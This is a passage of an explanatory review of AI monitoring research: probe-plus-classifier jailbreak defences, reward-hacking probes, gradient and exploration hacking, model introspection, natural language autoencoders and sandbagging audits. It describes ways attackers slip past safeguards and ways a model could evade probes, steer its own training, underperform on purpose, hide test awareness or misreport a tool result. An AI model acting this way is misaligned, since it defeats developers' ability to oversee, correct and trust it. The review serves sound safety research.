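Suppose an attack lowers the probe's score to 1, which is still high enough to escalate the exchange to the classifier, and the classifier scores it 5. The final score is 2.8. A system that refuses anything above 2 would refuse this exchange, although the probe's score alone would have let it through.

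Escalation also allows a lower first-stage threshold, because the second stage lets most escalated exchanges proceed. In a month of tests on live traffic, the probe escalated 5.5% of exchanges and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or about one in 110 of those escalated. In the earlier numerical example, if the threshold were lowered from 0 to −2, an attacker would have to change the activation by at least 10 instead of 6 to avoid the second stage.

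Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with three that had no probe. They counted an attack as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Compute is relative to the oldest system's.

| System | Compute | High-risk attacks found | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
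| One classifier that reads both sides | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and clear. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The gain in robustness is much less certain. If the new system were exactly as vulnerable as the previous cascade, 198,000 attempts would yield 1.7 high-risk attacks on average, and one or none would turn up about 48% of the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, this would happen about 12% of the time. (Both figures treat attempts as independent and equally skilled.)

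After an estimated 1,736 hours of work, no tester had found a jailbreak that got the protected model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the previous cascade either, but experts outside the programme later did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can't easily manipulate a model's internal representations. The tests partly support this when the attacker can only send text to a protected model. Probes have still failed on open models, where an attacker can study the activations and the probe directly.

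Evading a safeguard can also make the model's answers less useful. Testers found two ways to disguise requests from the oldest system, but one cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32%, and the other cut it to 49%. Because the loss varied this much, Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

### Do both stages fail on the same attacks?

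A second detector helps most when it catches what the first one misses. Suppose two detectors read the same input, and detector $i$ misses a share $m_i$ of attacks. By a formula that Alotaibi and Ahmed use, the share that both miss is

$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2, \qquad \sigma_i^2 = m_i - m_i^2$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of detector $i$'s misses, counting a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. Two detectors that each miss 10% will both miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5. The second detector still removes nearly half of the remaining attacks in that case, though a developer who assumed independence would expect it to remove 90%.

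Some evidence suggests that probes and text classifiers make different errors. On Anthropic's attack data, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku-based classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe and classifier also worked better than averaging the two text classifiers. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that an activation probe beat a text guard model by 31 percentage points on jailbreaks, but caught only 65% of harmful conversational requests, while the guard caught 97%. Both had false positive rates of 3% to 4%.

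*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) offers more direct evidence from a probe that detects instructions hidden in material a model reads. Optimizing an input against the probe cut its true positive rate from 100% to 48%, but lowered that of a separate text classifier only from 63% to 60%. The attack was specific to the probe, so a second stage would have caught some of what the probe missed. The test did not cover attackers who know about both detectors and could target both.

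Alotaibi and Ahmed are more sceptical about stacking safeguards. They attacked seven safeguards separately, including two probes, and recorded which harmful tasks got past each one. Tasks that got past one safeguard often got past the others. But two independent attacks on a model with no safeguards also succeeded on many of the same tasks, with a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards was measurably more correlated than that. Much of the overlap therefore seems to come from some tasks being easier to elicit, though the safeguards may also share weaknesses.

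Stacking had a serious drawback in these experiments. All seven safeguards together refused 83% of harmless requests, although combining their separate measurements had suggested 60%. Most of the protection came from one safeguard, a text classifier that cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 74% to 3%. Against a second kind, 19% of attacks still succeeded. The models are old and the exact rates won't carry over to Claude or Gemini, but the results are a good reason to test the assembled system against several kinds of attack.

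The performance of a language model in the second stage also depends heavily on its prompt. Across four prompts, the judge in *When Benchmarks Lie* caught from 11% to 93% of hidden instructions, with false positive rates from 1.4% to 18.9%. Adding such a judge to a probe could therefore help a lot or hardly at all.

### Monitoring agents for reward hacking

The same kind of detector can monitor the model itself for misbehaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for agents, models that carry out long tasks by taking actions. Goodfire studied three capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts. It defines reward hacking broadly, including reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution after being told to solve the problem independently.

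The researchers took the difference of means on simple, synthetic code examples and found a direction that accompanied hacking. To check what it represented, they searched internet text for the passages that activated it most. These included a description of computers designed to do well on speed tests and little else, and a story about a machine-learning system that hid information to cheat at its task. This suggests the direction represents something more general than a pattern in code.

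Goodfire reports that its probes catch hacks missed by language models that read the chain of thought, and that the probes generalise well beyond their training data. It also argues that a second language model is too slow and expensive to review every transcript, whereas probes can do so in real time. A developer could use a probe's alarm to pause a run or to find and repair a broken task. Goodfire has a commercial interest in these conclusions, so independent tests would be valuable.

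The high rate of hacking also makes the benchmarks an easier test. If a probe catches 80% of hacks and wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, 89% of its alarms are correct when half of all attempts are hacks, but only 7% of its alarms are correct when 1% of attempts are hacks.

These benchmarks also contain no attacker trying to fool the probe. They test whether it recognises hacks in unfamiliar settings, not whether it withstands a user who keeps rewording a request.

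## Could a model hide from a monitor deliberately, or steer its own training?

A monitor's score can fall during training without the model planning it, as happened in Wong and colleagues' coding runs. A capable model might also evade a monitor on purpose if it works out that the monitor exists and that a low score would serve its goals.

Training can select for evasion only if the monitor's scores affect the training, so a developer can remove that pressure by keeping the scores out. A model can plan to evade a monitor without that feedback, so planned evasion requires different precautions. The model may know about activation probes from its training data and try to evade them the first time a developer uses one. Reinforcement learning will also make planning to fool a monitor more common if it earns more reward.

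One way to test for deliberate evasion is to tell the model that monitoring is off. If its probe scores then rise, the earlier low scores probably depended on its belief that it was being monitored. If training has instead changed how the weights represent a hack, the scores should stay low whatever the prompt says. The test works only if the model believes the prompt.

### Hubinger's argument for gradient hacking

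A model with goals of its own might go further and try to control how training changes it. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective, which may differ from the one its developer intended. They suggested in a footnote that a deceptive mesa-optimizer might protect its objective by "hacking" its own gradient. In *Gradient hacking*, Hubinger (2019) expanded on the footnote. A model that hacks its gradient in this sense purposefully acts in ways that cause gradient descent to update it in a particular direction.

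Hubinger worried about a case much like monitoring with a probe. A developer has a tool that reliably detects deceptive reasoning inside a model, but runs it only once, after training, because it is expensive. The tool will catch a model that is still reasoning about deception at that point. But if the model could steer its training so that it behaved the same way out of fixed habit, the tool would find no deceptive reasoning.

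The argument can be set out like this:

1. Training has produced a model that pursues its own objective and behaves well only because this serves that objective.
2. The model knows enough about its training to predict how its behaviour will affect its weights.
3. Gradient descent is local. It changes the weights according to the slope of the loss at their current values.
4. The model can make its performance depend on its objective, for example by checking that the objective is intact and failing badly if it isn't.
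5. Any change to the objective would then raise the loss, so gradient descent leaves the objective alone. The check never has to trigger a failure, so it costs nothing and gradient descent leaves it alone too.
6. A model that can protect its objective can use similar means to turn its deceptive reasoning into habits that produce the same behaviour.

If all six premises hold, a dangerous model could pass a check at the end of training. Hubinger thought the last step was less straightforward than protecting an objective, though still possible. The proposed remedy was to run the tool throughout training to catch the deception as soon as it appears. This requires a tool that uses little compute, which is one point in favour of activation probes.

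### Why gradient descent should wear the mechanism away

Critics mostly attack premise 5. *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that a gradient hacker probably couldn't survive for long under ideal gradient descent on a fixed dataset.

At every step, training calculates how each weight affects the loss and changes all the weights at once. Suppose one part of a network makes another part give wrong answers whenever the model's objective changes. Once this raises the loss, gradient updates weaken the interfering part, its inputs and its outputs, and also make the other part less sensitive to it. These updates continue to change the interfering part as long as it affects the loss.

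Even a small cost adds up. Suppose the mechanism depends on a weight $w$ of size 1, and making that weight smaller lowers the loss with a slope $g$ of 0.01. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.001, each step reduces the weight by 0.00001, so it reaches zero after

$$\frac{w}{\eta\, g} = \frac{1}{0.001 \times 0.01} = 100{,}000 \text{ steps}$$

This calculation assumes a constant slope. In a real network, many other weights would also change, and some of those changes could disable the mechanism sooner.

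But the mechanism might not raise the loss until someone tampers with the objective. Hubinger's check is a threat of this kind, and Conjecture argues that threats don't work on gradient descent because it is local. Suppose that raising some weight from 0 to 0.5 steadily lowers the loss, but the check makes the model fail completely at 0.5. At 0.49, the loss still slopes down towards a higher weight, and the slope doesn't reflect the failure at 0.5. Training therefore raises the weight to 0.5, the loss jumps, and later updates can act on the weights that caused the jump. Premises 3 and 5 conflict here, because a purely local method can't avoid a failure that it hasn't yet encountered.

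Ngo (2021), in *Thoughts on gradient hacking*, had reached much the same conclusion by considering three versions of the threat. If the model fails beyond a sharp threshold, training pushes the model back and forth across it. If the probability of failure rises gradually, reinforcement learning can't respond until the first failure, because it learns from the reward received, not the expected reward. If the severity of failure grows gradually, training can settle at a point where the performance lost to failure balances the performance gained from further change. The model then keeps losing a little performance, which puts pressure on the mechanism that causes the failure.

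In each version the model has to carry out its threat repeatedly. Training should then reduce either its commitment to failing or its ability to notice changes in itself. Ngo grants that this could be difficult in an intelligent and determined model, because many slightly different versions of it might all decide that gradient hacking was a good idea.

Nobody has settled the question with a working example. EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* summarises a long discussion among researchers who tried to construct a gradient hacker, a model that steers its own training, by hand. They produced neither a good example nor a proof that none exists. For instance, it notes that multiplying a component's output by zero protects the component from gradients but also stops it from affecting anything else during training. Conjecture's scepticism also comes partly from failed attempts to build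 a toy gradient hacker, though its post acknowledges that these failures may just reflect a lack of creativity.

### What if the mechanism costs nothing, or erodes too slowly?

Hubinger replied to Ngo that a deceptive model would already have almost perfect loss, so pressure to reduce the loss would not change its objective. The mechanism would only need to resist random drift and training's tendency to favour some solutions over others. Hubinger argued that a gradually increasing failure would be enough for this.

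A toy model shows what the disagreement depends on. Let $x$ be how far the objective has moved, $b$ the benefit of moving it by one unit, and $k$ the strength of the protective mechanism:

$$L = -b\,x + \frac{k}{2}\,x^2$$

For a given $k$, training settles where the benefit and the penalty balance, at $x = b/k$. There, the slope of the loss with respect to $k$ is

$$\frac{x^2}{2} = \frac{b^2}{2k^2}$$

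If $b$ is zero, as Hubinger supposes, then $x$ and the slope both stay at zero. The mechanism doesn't raise the loss, so gradient descent doesn't remove it. If $b$ is positive, training weakens the mechanism, slowly at first and then faster. With a learning rate of 0.001, $k$ starting at 1 and $b$ at 0.1, the mechanism disappears after roughly 70,000 steps. With $b$ at 0.01, it takes nearly 7 million steps, so a mechanism can outlast training even if it raises the loss slightly.

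Ngo doubts that near-perfect loss is relevant to advanced systems, because they will have to act in environments too complex for a perfect score, and developers can always give them harder tasks. Hubinger's argument gains little from assuming i.i.d. data and ordinary prediction, because a language model that predicts text never gets close to zero loss and so can nearly always improve. It is less clear whether improving requires a change in the model's objective. A model might become better at programming while its objective stays the same, in which case $b$ could be close to zero even though the loss is not.

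Even a mechanism that doesn't hurt the model's performance may fade, because developers commonly use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, a weight that receives no other update loses 0.01% of its size per step and halves in about 6,900 steps. The mechanism would last longer if it used weights that the model also needed for its tasks, and this may be the most plausible way for one to survive. For example, if a model uses general reasoning to protect its objective, training can't remove that reasoning without making the model worse at other tasks, though it could still remove the inclination to use it this way.

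How long the weight takes to reach zero also depends on the optimizer. In the earlier example, a slope of 0.0001 instead of 0.01 would increase that time from 100,000 steps to 10 million. But Adam, a standard optimizer for language models, divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. A small but perfectly steady slope then moves the weight by about the learning rate at each step, so a weight of size 1 would reach zero in roughly 1,000 steps. Noise in the gradient would slow this down. Conjecture argues more generally that better optimizers should make gradient hacking harder.

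Real training also departs from the ideal because developers cap the size of updates, average gradients over batches and sometimes train in regions where the loss is nearly flat. Conjecture acknowledges that each departure might protect a gradient hacker, but argues that developers could inspect most of them without understanding the network in detail. The exception is a mechanism that would be hard to detect because its effects cancel out across the examples in a batch.

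A gradient hacker wouldn't need to influence its training permanently. Ngo (2022), in *Gradient hacking: definitions and examples*, considers medium-term influence enough. An effect that training would eventually remove could still last until deployment, or until the model is capable enough to misbehave in some other way.

### Why reinforcement learning is different

Conjecture's argument applies to training on data that the model can't influence. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it writes itself, so it can avoid learning a behaviour by never trying it. It doesn't have to protect any weights from the gradient.

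Suppose a model takes action A with probability $p$ and action B otherwise, and the actions earn rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$. A single number $z$ determines the probability through $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The expected reward is $J = p\,r_A + (1-p)\,r_B$, and its slope is

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = p(1-p)(r_A - r_B)$$

If A gets more reward, training makes it more likely, but the size of the update depends on how often the model already chooses it. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.001. At any given reward, the average update is therefore about 250 times smaller for the rare action.

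In supervised training, the developer supplies an example of action A, and training raises $\log p$ directly. The slope is then

$$\frac{d \log p}{dz} = 1 - p$$

which is largest when the model almost never chooses A. The table compares the two and adds how often a model would try the action in 100,000 answers, about as many as Wong and colleagues' model wrote in a 400-step coding run.

| Probability of the action | Update factor in reinforcement learning | Update factor in supervised training | Expected tries in 100,000 answers |
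|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 50,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 100 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | Nearly 1 | 0.1 |

If the action had a one-in-a-million probability, a run of that length would have only about a 10% chance of sampling it even once, and the reward can't reinforce an action that is never sampled.

GRPO partly compensates for this because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group. When one answer in a group of 16 earns 1 and the others earn 0, the successful answer has an advantage of almost 3.9, compared with 1 when half of the answers succeed. In the two-action example, this narrows the gap from about 250-fold to 125-fold. The division has no effect on a group in which every answer gets the same reward.

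Ngo discussed this possibility in 2022 and later renamed it "exploration hacking". Ngo now uses "credit hacking" as the broader term and reserves "gradient hacking" for cases that exploit gradient descent itself. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines exploration hacking as a model strategically changing what it tries during reinforcement learning to influence the outcome. The model affects the data used in training, whereas in gradient hacking it tries to affect how training responds to the data.

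A model that avoids a high-reward action isn't necessarily exploration hacking. It may be unable to perform the action, so Jang and colleagues' formal definition requires some sign of hidden ability, such as success on a similar prompt. The model may also have a good reason to avoid the action. In one of Ngo's examples, a model knows that taking over a datacentre would earn a high reward but never does it, because it has learned to obey humans. This would be gradient hacking under Ngo's broad 2022 definition, although the model is acting on a goal its developers wanted it to have. Ngo therefore doubted that gradient hacking was a very natural category.

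A model could undermine even a perfect training monitor through exploration hacking, which here means deliberately never misbehaving during training. The probe would then have nothing to flag, so a penalty couldn't discourage the misbehaviour, and it might appear in deployment. But the model would have to repeatedly recognise that it is being trained and choose to hold back. Its activations might reveal that planning even when they show no sign of the misbehaviour.

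### Have models done this?

Jang and colleagues fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models to underperform on particular tasks. Some of the models then resisted reinforcement learning meant to restore the ability, while keeping most of their performance on other tasks. A model's behavior can therefore defeat such training, but the researchers had to teach the models that behavior. Instructions in a prompt were much less effective than fine-tuning.

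A language model that read only these models' final outputs could reliably distinguish them from models that were genuinely less capable. Adding random noise to their weights sometimes improved performance on the suppressed task, which suggests that the noise disrupted the suppression before it destroyed the ability. Supervised training on correct answers restored performance fastest, as the formula above suggests. On one task, ten steps raised accuracy from 80% to 98%, the same level as a control model. On a coding task, the most resistant model recovered in about 100 steps.

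Such examples may not exist when developers want to find out whether a model has a dangerous ability, or when nobody can yet do the task well. Jang and colleagues suggest that examples from weaker models or easier tasks might help, but they leave most of this for future work. Their models also reasoned openly about underperforming, and a model that hid its reasoning could be harder to detect.

The researchers then tested whether frontier models of the time would exploration hack without being trained to. In some tests, the system prompt told the models only that they were in reinforcement learning and what consequences their results would have. Most answered honestly or deliberately gave wrong answers to avoid revealing dangerous information, without reasoning about how training would change them. When the prompt also supplied a strategy for underperforming, Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy fell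 by as much as 58 percentage points. This drop mainly shows that the model could follow the strategy, not that it would have chosen it.

Models seemed somewhat more likely to engage in exploration hacking when they found information about their training in files instead of the system prompt. Jang and colleagues ran 12 models 20 times in each condition. A language-model judge classified 17.9% of responses (43 of 240) as exploration hacking when the files contained the least information, and 23.3% (56 of 240) when they contained the most. This difference is small enough to be chance.

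Jang and colleagues conclude that frontier models do not exploration hack spontaneously. The system-prompt tests support this conclusion better than the file tests do. But even in the file tests, the models were only answering questions, and the researchers did not check whether their behaviour would persist through training. Many models reasoned about the training but did not act on it. To influence the outcome, a model would have to hold back consistently, because training can reinforce any lapse. Newer models have replaced the ones in this audit, so its results are weak evidence of how often current models would try.

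### Can a model sense its own activations?

Hiding from an activation probe poses an additional problem for a model, because the probe's score depends on the model's activations, which don't appear in the text. It would help if the model could detect its own activations and tell which way to change them.

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapted neurofeedback, a neuroscience method in which people see a live measurement of their brain activity and try to change it. The researchers chose a direction in a model's activations and gave the model a series of sentences, each labeled to show whether the model's activations on it scored high or low along that direction. They then asked the model to label a new sentence.

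The Llama and Qwen models got better at this as they saw more examples. They did best on a direction, in effect a linear probe, that logistic regression had found to separate moral from immoral behaviour. They could also label sentences along directions with no clear meaning, particularly when the activations varied a lot along them. But their accuracy was well below what the activations would in principle allow, and they had difficulty reporting many directions. Li and colleagues conclude that models can monitor only a small part of their internal activity.

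Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that the models may not have been monitoring their activations. If a direction separates moral from immoral sentences, a model can work out the labels by reading the sentences. They found that simple classifiers with access only to the input did as well as the models. When they changed the labels so that the meaning of the task no longer helped, the models' performance fell close to chance.

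Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tried to rule out this explanation by keeping the text fixed and changing the activations. They replaced part of a model's internal state with one that encoded a competing belief, and the model's report changed accordingly. This shows that the report depends on the internal state, but as Singh and colleagues point out, so does every answer a language model gives. A model that classifies a film review as positive also uses its activations, and nobody takes this as evidence of introspection. For a strong form of introspection, Singh and colleagues would want to see a separate process that represents the model's own computation.

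Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) also tested introspection by intervening directly on activations. Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations, added a vector representing a concept, and asked whether they noticed anything. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. The production models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so their actual false alarm rate is probably below about 3%. In the successful trials, the models reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so they could not have inferred it from their own output. Lindsey called the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

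A model may detect more than it reports. *Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that denied that a concept had been injected, although its activations contained a clear signal of the injection that weakened in the final layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work, the model's sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. The model's guesses about which of nine concepts had been injected carried 1.05 bits of information, about a third of what perfect identification would give. Random disturbance alone couldn't explain that information.

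A model that detects an injection still may not be sensing its own activations. Singh and colleagues added a third condition in which they manipulated the prompt's text instead of the activations. Three open models couldn't reliably distinguish the two kinds of interference, which suggests they may have been detecting that something was unusual, whatever its source. The researchers couldn't run this test on the Claude model from Anthropic's study because outsiders don't have the necessary access.

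*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) repeated several introspection experiments from the preceding year on a wide range of models and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. One complication is that training may teach models to deny having mental states, which affects their answers. Shiller describes the results as "fairly messy" and argues that such factors can account for much of the apparent introspection. Shiller doesn't rule out that the strongest proprietary models are different, but puts the burden of proof on researchers with access to them.

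This doubt offers limited reassurance about monitors, because a model doesn't need to sense its activations to choose wording that a probe is likely to score as harmless. It can predict from the text alone that an honest-sounding sentence will score as more honest, just as Singh and colleagues' input-only classifiers could predict the labels. Introspection matters more for representation evasion.

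### Can it control them?

Li and colleagues tested both kinds of control. They showed a model labelled sentences, then asked it to move its activations towards one of the labels. In one version the model wrote its own sentence, and in the other the researchers supplied a random one. The models had some success in both versions, but the effect was much smaller when the models could not choose the words. It was close to zero in early layers and generally grew in later layers and larger models.

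Choosing the words resembles semantic evasion, although Li and colleagues' model did not have to preserve any harmful content. Changing the activations for a fixed sentence is closer to representation evasion, but it works through the context and leaves the weights unchanged. The results suggest that models are much better at choosing the words. Li and colleagues expect realistic evasion to fall between the two versions of their test, because a model can usually choose its words but may also have to avoid making readers suspicious. They recommend that developers monitor directions that are hard for models to control.

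The model in these tests received far more help than usual. The strongest effects came after 256 labelled examples, each showing how the researchers' probe had scored a sentence. A deployed model that never sees a probe's scores would have to guess what the probe measures. This is a good reason not to show models their monitoring scores, whether or not they can introspect.

Lindsey tested whether models can control their activations without being given scores. Claude models copied out a sentence after being told either to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or not to think about it. Their activations represented the word more strongly when they were told to think about it than when they were told not to. Under both instructions, the representation was stronger than in trials that never mentioned the word. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect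 as telling the models to think about it.

This could be because later tokens draw some information from everything earlier in the prompt, so mentioning a word is enough to leave a trace, and an instruction can make the model draw on that word more or less. Suppressing a concept on request therefore seems difficult, at least for the models Lindsey tested. In Claude Opus 4.1, however, the trace returned to its normal level by the final layer. A probe that read only that layer could therefore miss a concept that was clearly present in the middle of the model, where developers usually place their probes.

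A model can get better at detecting concepts in its activations without getting much better at controlling them. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports that fine-tuning reliably taught a 7-billion-parameter model to detect and name injected concepts, up from a detection rate of only 1.2%. In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman trained another small model to detect every injected concept and name 84% of them. This training did little to improve the model's control of concepts in its activations. If the same holds for larger models, good introspection would not be evidence that a model can also hide from a monitor.

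Researchers can train models to lower monitors' scores on cue, but this does not show that a model would do so without that training.

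## How can a developer check that a monitor still works after training?

If a probe rarely fires after training, the developer needs to know whether the behaviour has stopped or the probe no longer detects it. Watching the model's behaviour isn't enough, because a probe can stop working even when the model rarely misbehaves. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used monitors as direct loss penalties, and those monitors stopped flagging known hacks even in runs where the model hardly ever hacked. A developer who checked only behaviour would have considered those runs successful and kept a broken monitor.

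### What each test can reveal

Most tests need reliably labeled transcripts that the developer collected before training and kept out of the training data. The easiest test is to run these transcripts through the trained model and apply the original probe at its original threshold. This shows whether the probe still catches old hacks, but the model may have learned new ones during training. To look for new hacks, the developer can run the trained model's answers through the original model, as Wong and colleagues did. The table adds tests based on the five levels of monitoring that Fel and colleagues define.

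| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe on saved transcripts | Whether known hacks still set off the alarm | New kinds of hack |
| Original probe on new answers, using the original model's activations | Whether the model now writes hacks that the probe always missed | Changes in the trained model's activations |
| New linear probe on the trained model | Whether the concept is still linearly readable at that layer | Behaviour with no labelled examples |
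| Nonlinear probe, or a probe on another layer | Whether the concept survives in another form or place | Whether the model uses that information |
| Monitor that never influenced training | Misbehaviour that gets past the training monitor | Misbehaviour that gets past both |

A monitor kept out of training is most useful if it differs from the one used in training, because similar monitors can share weaknesses, as the judges in Wong and colleagues' runs did. A text monitor, or a probe trained on different data from a distant layer, is therefore a better check than a near copy of the training monitor.

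All these tests need enough examples. If a probe catches all $n$ hacks in a random sample, the developer can be 95% confident only that

$$\text{TPR} \ge 0.05^{1/n}$$

Catching five out of five confirmed hacks supports a true positive rate above 55%, and supporting a rate above 90% takes 29 out of 29. The same formula applies to false alarms, so having none in 300 honest transcripts supports a false positive rate below 1%. Developers usually have plenty of honest transcripts but may have few confirmed hacks.

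### Fitting a probe to a handful of examples

Refitting the monitor requires labelled cases of the same behaviour the developer is struggling to find. Developers can produce examples by prompting the model to misbehave, but these may be poor substitutes for real cases, as Hollinsworth and colleagues found with instructed lies. A few real cases could therefore be very valuable.

Tyagi and Heimersheim tested how well probes work with only 1 to 10 positive examples, in a 2025 workshop paper posted in October 2026. They compared balanced training sets with sets that added many negatives (1,750 for detecting spam emails with Gemma-2-9B and 340 for detecting dishonesty with Llama-3.3-70B).

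A difference-of-means probe shows why extra negatives help, and why they can't help very much. If both classes have the same scatter, the random error in the probe's direction has a variance proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n^+} + \frac{1}{n^-}$$

where $n^+$ and $n^-$ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With five of each, this is 0.4. With five positives and 1,750 negatives it is about 0.2, and no number of further negatives can bring it below that. A fitted probe can also use the negatives to learn which directions vary for unrelated reasons.

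The table shows how much the extra negatives changed the average performance of the five best probe designs. The last two rows show results for the email probes on text-message spam.

| Test | Positive examples | Change in AUROC | Change in TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Email spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| Dishonesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
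| Dishonesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| Text-message spam | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 points |
| Text-message spam | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

The gains are modest, and they mostly disappear on the unfamiliar data, where a monitor for a new kind of misbehaviour would have to work.

Tyagi and Heimersheim had GPT-4o-mini write new spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and the true positive rate by 10.4 points, roughly as much as doubling the real examples would have. Ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse on average, apparently because they learned the style of the synthetic emails.

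Spam is an easy concept for a modern model, and the dishonest answers came from prompts that pressured the model to contradict information it had. Neither closely resembles rare, subtle misbehavior. Synthetic data is also harder to trust for that kind of misbehavior, because the misbehaving model may be the only one that can write realistic examples.

A developer with ten real cases also has to test the probe on some of them. If the probe is fitted on five and catches the other five, its true positive rate could still be only 55%. Such a probe may be more useful for searching transcripts than as an alarm. People can read the highest-scoring transcripts and use any hacks they confirm as labels to train a better probe.

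### Reading activations without labels

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a written description without needing any labelled examples of misbehaviour. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimises the error

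$$\|h - R(z)\|^2$$

where $R(z)$ is the reconstruction. Both copies first train on summaries of text, written by Claude Opus 4.5, so that the descriptions start out readable. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions with a low error, while the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The reconstructions accounted for 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations after the summaries, and 60% to 80% by the end.

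Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, as if the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to look for and find faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

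In another case, they rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 as though the tool had returned it. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and mentioned deception only at the final answer. Attribution graphs, which trace how internal features contribute to an output, supported this account.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs, found using NLAs, that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. These signs appeared in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, 26% of problems in a standard programming benchmark, and less than 1% of ordinary conversations. This matters for checking monitors because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

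Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure of this belief changed as expected. It generally fell when they made the prompts more realistic. It also rose when they steered the activations towards a representation of being tested, and fell when they steered them away from it. The measure's percentages are still not calibrated. On a blackmail test, descriptions of 50 random tokens per transcript showed less awareness than the model openly expressed.

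The descriptions often contain invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific claims, and that claims repeated across several tokens were more likely to be true. They could check only claims about the text, but claims about the model's reasoning may be wrong in the same way.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the training objective allows a description to contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does.

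*Train the Model, Not the Reader* supports this argument. It audited an NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B by replacing specific claims in the NLA's explanations with false ones. The replacement made a detectable difference to the reconstruction for only about 2% of the claims, though the test was insensitive and probably missed some. In synthetic experiments, the verbaliser and reconstructor also developed private codes, in which false wording helped the reconstructor recover the activation. A separately trained reconstructor couldn't use most of these codes, so swapping in such a reconstructor is one way to detect them.

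Longer training does not reliably improve a natural language autoencoder. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that scores on all their evaluations improved over the first 100 steps, but some then declined even as reconstruction kept improving. Rewarding factual claims in a short final phase of training made the descriptions more accurate. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) limited the growth of false claims by modelling the range of activations that fit a description instead of predicting a single one.

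NLAs also require too much compute to replace probes. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so running an NLA on every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. A developer can use NLAs to look for suspicious themes in a sample, confirm those themes by other means, and use the confirmed cases as labeled examples for a probe.

### What blind audits found

In a blind audit, investigators examine models without knowing which ones have a planted behaviour. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the UK AI Security Institute ran with partners. A red team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. A blue team had to find those two. After 160 person-hours, it had classified only one of the five models correctly. After another 80 person-hours,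 during which it could also train the models, it had classified two correctly.

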